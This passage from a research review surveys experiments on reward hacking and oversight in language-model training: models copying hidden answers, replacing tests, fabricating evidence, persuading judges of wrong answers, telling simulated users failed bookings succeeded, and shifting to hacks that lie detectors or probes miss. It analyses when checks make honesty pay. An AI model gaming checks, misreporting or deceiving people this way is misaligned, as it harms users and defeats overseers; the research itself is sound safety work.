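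The judge is the weakest part of the evidence. The published hand-checked examples come from the untrained model and mostly show that the judge can find real errors. They provide much less evidence about the errors it might miss in the trained model's work. Repeating the check three times helps with random mistakes but not with errors the judge consistently misses.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a different judge, Anthropic's Claude. Among right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 26% had flawed reasoning before reinforcement learning and 8% did after training on answers alone. Adding a filter that also scored the reasoning steps lowered the figure to 6%. The 26% comes from a different set of problems than the other two figures, so the size of the drop from 26% is uncertain.

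Rewarding a lucky answer doesn't necessarily make bad reasoning more common. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. On 17% to 30% of these problems, depending on the model, the model sometimes earned a reward but never improved. Its right answers to these problems often came with incoherent or incorrect steps. Ensuring that every group of eight attempts contained one right answer didn't help.

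Chen and colleagues found that training on these lucky answers would push the model's weights in directions that had little in common with what it learned from other problems. The answers passed the filter but contributed nothing useful to later runs. A hack that always works differs from a lucky answer because the model can repeat it.

### Reasoning that the answer does not need

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning at all.

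The first, causal importance, cuts the reasoning off at successive points and makes the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k words or word fragments, and p_T is the probability after all T of them, then

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is near zero if the model has settled on its answer before it starts reasoning. The second measure, sufficiency, gives the reasoning to another language model, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning is sufficient if the second model reaches the same answer both times.

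Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles, rewarding only its answers. Accuracy improved overall, but the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 and its sufficiency fell on 17. In an extreme case, by the end of training on a number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B wrote only "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from its instructions.

They then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, the model that wrote out its reasoning was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the other puzzles, it was 18 points more accurate. So the written reasoning tended to become empty on puzzles where it wasn't helping.

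This is compatible with the findings of Wen and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Wen and colleagues count a correct explanation as a success even if it has no influence on the answer, whereas such an explanation scores near zero on causal importance, which Yu and colleagues measured. Wen and colleagues also used a model ten times larger and tested it on competition mathematics, where it is hard to reach the answer without working through the steps. When Yu and colleagues trained their model on difficult mathematics problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%.

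Both results are consistent with the theorem, which predicts better reasoning only where sound reasoning makes a right answer more likely. The papers disagree mainly in their titles, since one describes an effect of answer-only rewards and the other denies a guarantee.

A model that solves a puzzle without using its written reasoning is still performing the task genuinely if the user only wanted the answer. But a reviewer who reads that reasoning to look for deviations learns little from it, which weakens oversight. Yu and colleagues partly fixed this. On eight of the worst puzzles, fine-tuning on 64 worked solutions before reinforcement learning raised causal importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4 by the end of training. Adding a reward for either measure also made the reasoning more useful without lowering accuracy.

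A model that reasons better may not have become better at recognizing mistakes. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted errors in solutions and tried to detect them from the internal activity of a model with 1 billion parameters. Their detectors worked about equally well at all 13 stages of answer-only training. The study covers one small model and school-level mathematics.

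### Keeping only the runs that pass

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of an outcome filter in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They gave Qwen2.5-3B mathematics problems with the correct answer hidden in the prompt, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. To tell whether the model had really solved a problem, they replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still got the problem right. They call the share of problems it still got right "true accuracy".

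Reinforcement learning produced a true accuracy of 48.4% without hidden answers and 5.7% with them. These figures come from two separate training runs, not one model before and after. The same comparison on programming problems gave 36.5% without hidden answers and 16.2% with them.

To test the filter itself, Wang and colleagues stopped the training with hidden answers early, before hacking became dominant. They had the model attempt all the training problems, kept the runs with right answers, and fine-tuned it on a random selection of those. They compared this with a selection made using gradient fingerprints, a method for detecting hacks from the model's internal calculations.

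| Training | True accuracy, mathematics | True accuracy, programming |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without hidden answers | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with hidden answers | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| The same, stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on passing runs | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on runs chosen by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% |

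Keeping only the passing runs slightly improved results in mathematics and worsened them in programming. The test sets had 440 and 271 problems, so these changes amount to about seven and ten problems and could be partly chance. The filter was also applied only once, whereas the much larger drop, to 5.7%, happened when reinforcement learning continued to reward the hidden answers.

A gradient fingerprint summarizes how the model's weights would change if it trained on a given run. Wang and colleagues compressed each fingerprint to 1,024 numbers and divided the runs into two groups by similarity. A strong language model then looked at 16 runs from each group and judged which group was mostly hacks. In mathematics, 88% of the runs this method selected as genuine were genuine.

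The fingerprint filter recovered about 37% of the accuracy lost to hidden answers in mathematics and about 22% in programming, measured from the point where training stopped. It is not a pure outcome filter, because it also uses information about how the model produced the answer. Using such information doesn't always help. Another detection method, which cuts the reasoning short, raised true accuracy to 35.0% in mathematics but lowered it to 15.4% in programming.

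Wang and colleagues repeated the test on multiple-choice logic questions with no hidden answers, where the only shortcut was guessing. Fine-tuning on passing runs raised accuracy from 45.6% to 48.3%, and the fingerprint filter raised it to 53.5%. Fine-tuning on passing runs may have worked better here than in the earlier test because a guess is usually wrong, whereas a hidden answer is always right. However, its gain was only about six of the 230 test questions.

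### Starting frequency, difficulty and model

The Countdown experiment gives the strongest evidence that the starting frequency of hacks can decide the outcome, because Khalifa and colleagues changed only the examples. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how long hacks took to make up half of all attempts in 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. But some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point than models that hacked less.

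The timing also depended on the training setup. More attempts per problem made hacking take over sooner, as one would expect if the model first has to find a rare hack. Moving from easy problems to hard ones also sped it up, which is surprising because early success on easy problems might be expected to reinforce honest work first. Deng and colleagues built a simulator to compare different orders of the same problems and found one that let the model train about 97% longer before hacking took over.

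Difficulty affects how often models try to hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three games, including Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, at five levels of difficulty. Most of the models hacked more as the games got harder. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports the same tendency in newer AI agents working on command-line tasks. Both tested finished models, so they don't show the effect of filtering. But they suggest that hard tasks favor hacking in two ways, by lowering the honest pass rate and by giving the filter more hacks to keep.

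In Countdown, the teacher cheated when it was stuck, but Qwen2.5-7B learned to cheat on puzzles it could have solved. Puzzle difficulty therefore explains the hacks in the training examples better than it explains the trained model's behavior.

Some models also hacked more than others, for reasons nobody has isolated. Llama-3.1-8B received the same examples and rewards as Qwen2.5-7B but hardly ever hacked. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training might explain this. Size alone doesn't, because the larger Qwen models hacked more than Qwen3-4B, while the larger Llama model hacked less than the smaller one. The comparison by size is also unreliable because the researchers updated all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models but only a small set of added weights in the larger ones.

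Llama-3.1-8B may not be immune to hacking. Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over at different times when they repeated the same training on the same model. A longer run, or a higher share of hacks in the examples, might have changed the result, as it did for Llama-3.2-3B.

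## Experiments in which people or simulated audiences judge the result

How tidy or persuasive code looks doesn't affect whether it passes a test suite, but a human judge may trust a confident tone, run out of time, or see only part of what the AI system did. A model can therefore pass more often with a human judge by making wrong answers more convincing, even if its work gets no better. In the earlier formulas, this raises β, the pass rate of faulty reasoning.

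Citations are a simple example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking reveals whether an answer is sourced or just looks sourced, and that training on preferences skips this laborious step. Judges' beliefs also affect which answers they prefer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched their own beliefs.

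### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes models better at their tasks or better at convincing people. (A different team wrote the proof about correct reasoning.) In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems.

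The training reward imitated human judgment. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, which predict human ratings. One was trained on ratings of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

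Real people then judged work the models produced before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
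| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Whether wrong answers were approved more often than right ones can be estimated roughly from the error rates. If half of the answers are right, the approval rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones equals 1 − 2 × the error rate. Before training, the approval rate was higher for right answers, by about 14 points in the first setting and 18 in the second. After training, it was 17 points higher for wrong answers in the first setting and only 4 points higher for right answers in the second.

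The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one case, its program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was easier to read, and the student found the mistake.

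Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. The models got better at the tasks, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. When the models answered questions, the training did not improve their explanations, so judges often remained unsure. When better answers gain so little approval, a filter favors persuasion over honest improvement.

### What happened when the model could read the story

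Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original experiment's code. The code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The reward model received no passage. When they reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

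They then reran the general-reward version with a newer model, full passages for both the model and the reward model, and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. To isolate the effect of the full passages, they shortened them again and kept the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

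The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real judges often can't check a long document. That is a fair reason to restrict the judge, but it doesn't explain why the model couldn't read the full story. With the story cut off, the model had almost no honest way to improve, like the digital moths that could survive only by hiding. Once the model and the reward model had the full story, a reward based on human preferences favored correct answers.

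The rerun covered only one of the three settings and had no human judges. Chandna and colleagues also found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they did not repeat that training. The original human results show that people can become worse at judging a model after the model is trained. But they are weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval has this effect, because the model so often lacked the information it needed.

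### Users who can be misled

When users rate a model's responses, the model has information about the person judging it, which it usually lacks when paid raters do the judging. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. These simulated users asked for help with personal problems, bookings, risky decisions or political questions.

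Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds of training. The model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted support for it, and to agree with extreme political views. In the booking task, the tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see, so even a more skilled model could not have made a real booking. Honest reports of the failure tended to earn a thumbs-down, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The agent in the graphics-driver example from Lang and colleagues similarly learned to suppress its error messages.

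Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the personal-problems task easy to mislead. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged harmful behavior with them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This result supports both arguments about outcome filters. The same training rewarded whatever advice each group of users approved of, whether good or harmful. An average over all users would have suggested that the training favored good advice. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

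The researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings, which the filter missed. It talked users out of booking ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). Mixing in standard safety training data improved scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the data.

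The same problems appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers had designed to reward harmful behavior. It shows that models can learn through training to find and exploit vulnerable users, but not how many real users are vulnerable in this way. In a milder case involving a real product, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

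### Winning over customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, then chose between two messages.

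The researchers compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and drops the other, so it is an outcome filter. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

In the table below, a gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%. The first figure is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback. Another model, GPT-4o, counted the deceptive messages, checking sales messages for misleading claims and messages in the other two arenas for numbers that weren't in the source.

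| Arena and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | +0.1 / +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | +6.3 / +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | +2.4 / +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | +4.2 / +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | +5.4 / +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
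| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | +2.8 / +2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |

Deception rose in every case except Llama's social media posts, where it fell under both methods even though the model won more often. Llama's posts had started with nearly five times as many invented numbers as Qwen's. Text feedback produced slightly larger gains on average, and the two methods had similar effects on harmful content overall.

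Deception seems to have caused little of the competitive success in El and Zou's experiments, though they present the rise in deception as a tradeoff for that success. Even if every deceptive message beat every honest one, each extra percentage point of deceptive messages would add only about half a point to the win rate. For Qwen's social media posts, where deception rose the most, that would account for at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained with text feedback, and for Llama's sales pitches, less than 0.2 of about 6 points.

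Most of the gain must therefore have come from something else, such as a more appealing style, unless the checks missed many deceptive messages. They may have missed many, because a post could mislead readers without containing invented numbers. The study also did not measure whether the messages became more useful or informative. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they were judging which description made them more likely to buy, not which was more accurate.

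The relative increases can also sound larger than they are. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 to 15 pitches out of 1,024. The abstract pairs a 6.3% sales gain from one training method with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the other.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, location and income instead of by a short biography. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and disinformation on social media rose sharply only for Qwen with text feedback. Whether deception increases when models win more often therefore depends partly on the audience.

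### Whether the misleading part wins

A newer experiment measured which persuasive strategies were associated with success. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model, to convict. The reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

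When the juror began at 10%, training raised Qwen3-4B's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication was also more common when the juror was harder to convince. After training, it appeared in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a stubborn one. This fits the earlier prediction that shortcuts gain most where honest attempts often fail.

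Wei and colleagues then analyzed 8,800 trials, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and instructions used. Misrepresentation, fabricated evidence and pressure on the juror to change its belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with success. Logical argument was also associated with success. This is better evidence that misleading content wins than a rise in deception during training alone would be, but it is still a correlation. A prosecutor that makes up evidence may also present more arguments, and the juror may respond to their number.

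In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models. The models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 percentage points of opinion change. The training and prompting methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. One possible explanation is that a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of true ones and adds false ones, and that the false claims are no more persuasive than the true ones.

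In the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried something close to a pure outcome filter by fine-tuning open models on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which produced no significant gain in persuasion. Using a reward model to pick the reply predicted to be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at each turn added 2.3 percentage points. Filtering whole conversations may be a weak form of selection because a person's change of mind depends on much besides the model's arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) again found that the AI's advantage over people came mainly from supplying more information quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length.

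Results from studies of bargaining and bidding are mixed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training agents only to get better deals made them less honest, even though nothing in the reward favored deception. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning produced no clear change. Lying more also doesn't always help. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), the stronger group of models won 80% of multi-turn bidding contests when the instructions did not mention deception, but lied more and won 66% when the instructions allowed it.

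Wei and colleagues also tested whether honest persuasion could improve if lying was penalized. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misleading or coercive strategy that a judge model found in a trial. After 200 training steps, the models used about 55% fewer of these strategies and were still more persuasive than before training, though they gained much less than models trained without the penalty. The models could improve honestly, but dishonest methods were more effective. The reduction may be overstated because the same judge model was used to set the penalties and measure the result.

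Other remedies worked less well when used without a penalty. Examples of honest persuasion reduced misconduct at first, but much of the effect disappeared during reinforcement learning. Models trained to recognize fabricated claims did so almost perfectly, but still used nearly as many misleading and coercive strategies as before.

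## Experiments with partial oversight

The worked model predicts that filtering favors honest work once a check catches a large enough share of deviations, and that the share needed depends on how often honest work succeeds. Three research groups have trained language models under checks that caught only some deviations. They set or measured the detection rates, so their results can be compared with the prediction.

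### Training with a lie detector

For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations in which a user asks an AI assistant about awkward information it has. For example, the assistant knows that an app has recommended unsuitable content to minors, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation has a truthful reply and a deceptive one that directly contradicts the assistant's information.

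The experiment models a developer with two groups of raters. Cheap raters don't notice lies and prefer them to the truth, while expensive raters always notice them. The developer can't afford to send every reply to the expensive raters, so a lie detector selects the suspicious ones for them to review. Cundy and Gleave built the detector, which uses the model's internal activity, from 5% of the examples. They could set it to catch anywhere from about a third of the lies to nearly all of them, but catching over 99% meant wrongly flagging more than 10% of the truthful replies.

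A lie that the detector missed scored 2 points, a truthful reply 1 point, and a caught lie −1. A formula, rather than human raters, chose one reply from each pair based on these scores, with some randomness, so that an uncaught lie beat a truthful reply about 73% of the time.

Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these choices in two ways. In on-policy training, the model wrote eight replies to each question, and a reward model trained on the choices scored them. In off-policy training, the model learned directly from the pairs in the dataset. GPT-4o judged the trained models' replies to new questions and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

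With on-policy training, the model became mostly honest at high detection rates, but deception jumped to more than 85% of replies once the detection rate fell below about 75%. With off-policy training, deception rose gradually as detection got worse, but it stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates.

| Training | Lies the detector caught | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
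| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

Both methods used the same information, so the difference probably comes from exploration. A model that writes eight replies to one question can learn which of them scores best, but it is much harder to learn which features of a lie matter from one lie and one truthful reply per question.

### Staying close to an honest model

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In this experiment the starting model rarely lied, so the penalty also favored honesty.

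When the detector caught about 70% of lies and this penalty was weak, about 90% of replies were uncaught lies. Deception fell toward zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies, and it made no significant difference in off-policy training.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tests a narrower version that penalizes changes in how the model processes the task description, but not changes in its answers. On three tasks, the penalty kept reward hacking under 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Accuracy stayed the same or improved.

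Staying close to the starting model preserves whatever habits that model has, so it helps only if that model is honest to begin with.

### The detection rate that random misses would require

The published scores make it possible to calculate when lying should stop paying. If the detector catches a share r of lies at random, a lie earns on average

−1 · r + 2 · (1 − r) = 2 − 3r

A truthful reply scores 1, which is the higher score whenever r is above one third. On-policy training did not use these scores directly, because the reward model learned from choices between replies. Under the formula that made those choices, the truthful reply would win most comparisons at detection rates above about 38%, only slightly more than one third.

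The observed threshold was about twice as high, at roughly 60% to 75% depending on the reward model and on which of the paper's results one uses. The honest starting model and the penalty for moving away from it can't explain the gap, since both should have lowered the threshold.

A better explanation is that the detector's misses formed a pattern the model could learn. If the model mainly tells lies the detector misses, its lies earn more than 2 − 3r points on average. If it told only such lies, it would earn 2 points per lie, and any detection rate below 100% would be too low.

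One result supports this explanation. Cundy and Gleave also trained a stronger reward model on the exact scores, which gave it better information about which lies had gone uncaught. Honesty then required a detection rate above about 75%, compared with about 60% with the standard reward model.

Training may have favored honesty at high detection rates because there were too few uncaught lies to learn from. The training data contained 58,500 lies. A detector that catches 95% of them misses about 2,900, and one that catches 57% misses about 25,000.

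Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the full explanation. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of uncaught lies that the stronger reward model identified rose only from about 35% to 55%, while deception rose from about 25% to 90%. However, once the average lie scores slightly more than the truth, continued training can make lying dominant.

### Random spot checks and automatic penalties

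A detector with blind spots can still be much better than random spot checks. Suppose 10% of 120,000 replies are lies and the developer can afford only 18,000 reviews. If it chooses the replies to review at random, the reviews catch 15% of the lies, so a lie earns an average of 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 points, more than a truthful reply earns.

In Cundy and Gleave's worked example, the same number of reviews is enough to find 300 lies, train a detector on them, and review everything it flags. This detector catches 80% of lies. If its misses were random, a lie would earn −0.4 points on average.

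They also tried a cheaper version in which every flag led to a penalty without review. In their main setup, with a detector that caught 80% of lies, this would save 48,600 expensive reviews. It worked about as well as the original for detection rates from 50% to 90%, but deception rose again above 90%, where false alarms were common. The rise depends largely on one trained model, so it is only weak evidence that making a detector too sensitive can increase deception when nobody reviews its flags.

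### Hard and easy problems

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model against a detector whose misses were truly random, a comparison Cundy and Gleave did not make. They also tested how task difficulty affects hacking.

They trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on three tasks with loopholes:

- **Coding:** Correct solutions earned 3 points, plus 0.5 if the code compiled. The model could earn the same reward by replacing the tests with its own.
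- **Medical chat:** Matching a physician's answer earned 1 point. A wrong answer earned 0.5 if it agreed with the patient's suggestion.
- **Biographies:** The number of facts counted twice as much as their accuracy, so the model could gain by inventing facts.

The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. A coding run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions, or if the share of correct solutions fell below half its starting level.

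Without a check, all ten runs on hard coding problems ended up hacking, compared with six of ten on easier ones. The model initially solved 20% of the hard problems and 49% of the easier ones. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easier problems. With only ten runs in each group, the difference in how many runs hacked could be partly chance, but the delay was statistically much clearer.

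To check whether hacking was only delayed, Wong and colleagues extended the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change. As with the Countdown-Code models that stayed honest, the model may have produced too few hacks for training to reinforce. Solving more problems honestly also reduces the advantage of any hack that does appear.

The medical task shows why a model might always agree with the patient, even though a correct answer earns 1 point and wrongly agreeing earns only 0.5. Half of the patients' suggestions were correct, so a model that always agreed would average 0.75 points. A model that ignored the suggestions would have to be right 75% of the time to match this, and Qwen3-4B started at 25%.

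### How accurate the check must be

In the coding task, the usual penalty was 3 points, the same as the reward for a correct solution. Wong and colleagues compared the expected rewards for hacking and honest work, assuming that a check is 90% accurate and that honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, about the solve rate when hacking began to spread.

A caught hack keeps only the 0.5 points for code that compiles, and an uncaught one earns 3.5:

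0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for compiling and, on average, 1.05 for correctness. It loses 0.3 on average to false alarms:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work therefore has the higher expected reward. The figure of 1.25 holds if the check wrongly flags 10% of all honest attempts, including those that fail the tests.

The same rewards give the break-even accuracy for any solve rate s. If the check has accuracy a for both hacks and honest attempts, then

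Hacking: 3.5 − 3a

Honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

These are equal when

a = 1 − s/2

At a solve rate of 35%, the check must be more than 82.5% accurate. At the starting solve rates, the required accuracy is 90% for the hard problems and about 76% for the easier ones. So a check with 80% accuracy and random errors could be good enough for the easier problems but not for the hard ones.

The result depends on which honest attempts the check wrongly penalizes. If false alarms affected only correct solutions, the worked model's formula would apply and the break-even accuracy would be 1/(1 + s), or 74% at a solve rate s of 35%.

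### Random errors and real errors

Wong and colleagues simulated imperfect checks for hacking by randomly flipping some of the true labels. They compared these with two real checks, a probe (a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity) and a language model acting as judge. Most runs with the real checks still ended in hacking. The simulated checks with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real checks of the same or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at improving honest performance.

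Before training, the judge caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of honest attempts. If these rates had stayed fixed, then at a solve rate of 35%, hacking would have earned about 1.48 points and honest work about 1.44. The simulated check with 70% accuracy caught about as many hacks but wrongly flagged 30% of honest attempts, which gives 1.4 points for hacking and only 0.65 for honest work. The judge should therefore have protected honest work much better than the simulated check. In practice it did no better, which suggests that the pattern of its errors canceled its advantage.

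The judge's accuracy also fell during training, by 43 percentage points in the first three runs. Three other judges that played no part in the training lost 30 to 34 points on the same runs. This is evidence that different judges can share blind spots.

A judge's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to the trained model's performance when Wong and colleagues compared two judges. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B both started at about 85% accuracy, but the model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B.

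The most effective probe was trained on actual hacks from earlier runs of the same coding task. It suppressed hacking both when the researchers repeated those runs and when they changed the order of the data. But the probe became less sensitive in the reordered runs, even though hacking did not spread. In one run with another probe, which gave many false alarms, the model never hacked, but the share of known hacks the probe could detect fell from 89% to 48%. A developer who measured only hacking would have missed this loss of oversight.

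### Dropping flagged runs or penalizing them

Wong and colleagues also compared screening with penalties. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better but tended to make the probe less sensitive. With screening, hacking still emerged, but the probe kept its sensitivity. Screening did not have this benefit with the judge.

The most surprising result was that hacking still emerged in four of the ten runs in which the researchers used the true labels to remove every hack from training.

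This is because a run counted as a hack only if the model replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Runs in which the model replaced the tests but also produced a correct solution stayed in training, as did runs in which the replacement failed.

Screening out runs that replace the tests without solving the problem can encourage hacking. Suppose the model replaces the tests in 100 runs and solves the problem in 20 of them. Perfect screening removes the other 80, so the remaining 20 all pass. If honest runs also solve the problem 20% of the time, their pass rate stays at 20% because their failures remain in the data. Replacing the tests then appears to work five times as well as leaving them alone, even though it doesn't affect whether the model solves the problem.

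The worked model suggested that dropping flagged runs could stop deviation if the reviewer caught every case. This experiment adds the condition that the label must cover the behavior that leads to deviation, even in attempts that turn out well. If the hacks were penalized instead of dropped, they would still discourage replacing the tests.

For the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues combined more sensitive checks with easier tasks in place of some hard ones. They also used a more capable judge or, when the check was a probe, screening instead of a penalty. The next table shows the change in the hacking rate compared with no check.

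| Task | Check | Simple design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of models trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the biography task, the improved judge eliminated hacking but did not fully restore honest performance. Only 32% of the facts were correct, compared with 49% after training without the loophole.

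These results came with many false alarms. The improved medical probe caught 75% of hacks instead of 18%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 48%. This can still be worthwhile for screening. For every 100 runs of each kind, the original probe would leave 82 hacks and 90 honest runs, while the improved one would leave 25 hacks and 52 honest runs. The developer would lose almost half of the honest data, but honest runs would be kept about twice as often as hacks.

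### When a check detects only one kind of hack

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training with a check that caught every hack of one kind and none of the others. They used the arithmetic puzzles from Countdown-Code, which allow several kinds of hack.

The model, Qwen3-8B, had first learned from examples that included some hacks. Before reinforcement learning, it hacked in 4.7% of all runs and used the visible kind of hack in 2% of all runs, so the check's detection rate was about 43%.

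Without intervention, the model learned to use the visible kind in most runs. When Ward and colleagues penalized flagged runs, the visible kind disappeared, but a kind the check could not detect rose to about 26% of runs. The detection rate fell from 43% to essentially zero, though the check had not changed. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, as the worked model predicts for a complete blind spot.

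The penalty still reduced total hacking, since the untreated model hacked in most runs. The danger is that the developer cannot see the hacks that remain. Ward and colleagues simulated a developer who chose the best-looking model using only the reward and the check's flags. Among the conventionally trained models, this developer would have picked one that hacked in 28% of runs but appeared not to hack at all.

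The same thing happened in six simpler tasks with a much smaller model. Both penalties and screening nearly eliminated the visible hacks, but undetected ones remained common. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and checks for which penalties would fail in this way, so the experiments show that this failure is possible but don't measure how often real checks have such blind spots.

### Using the check to decide which parameters learn

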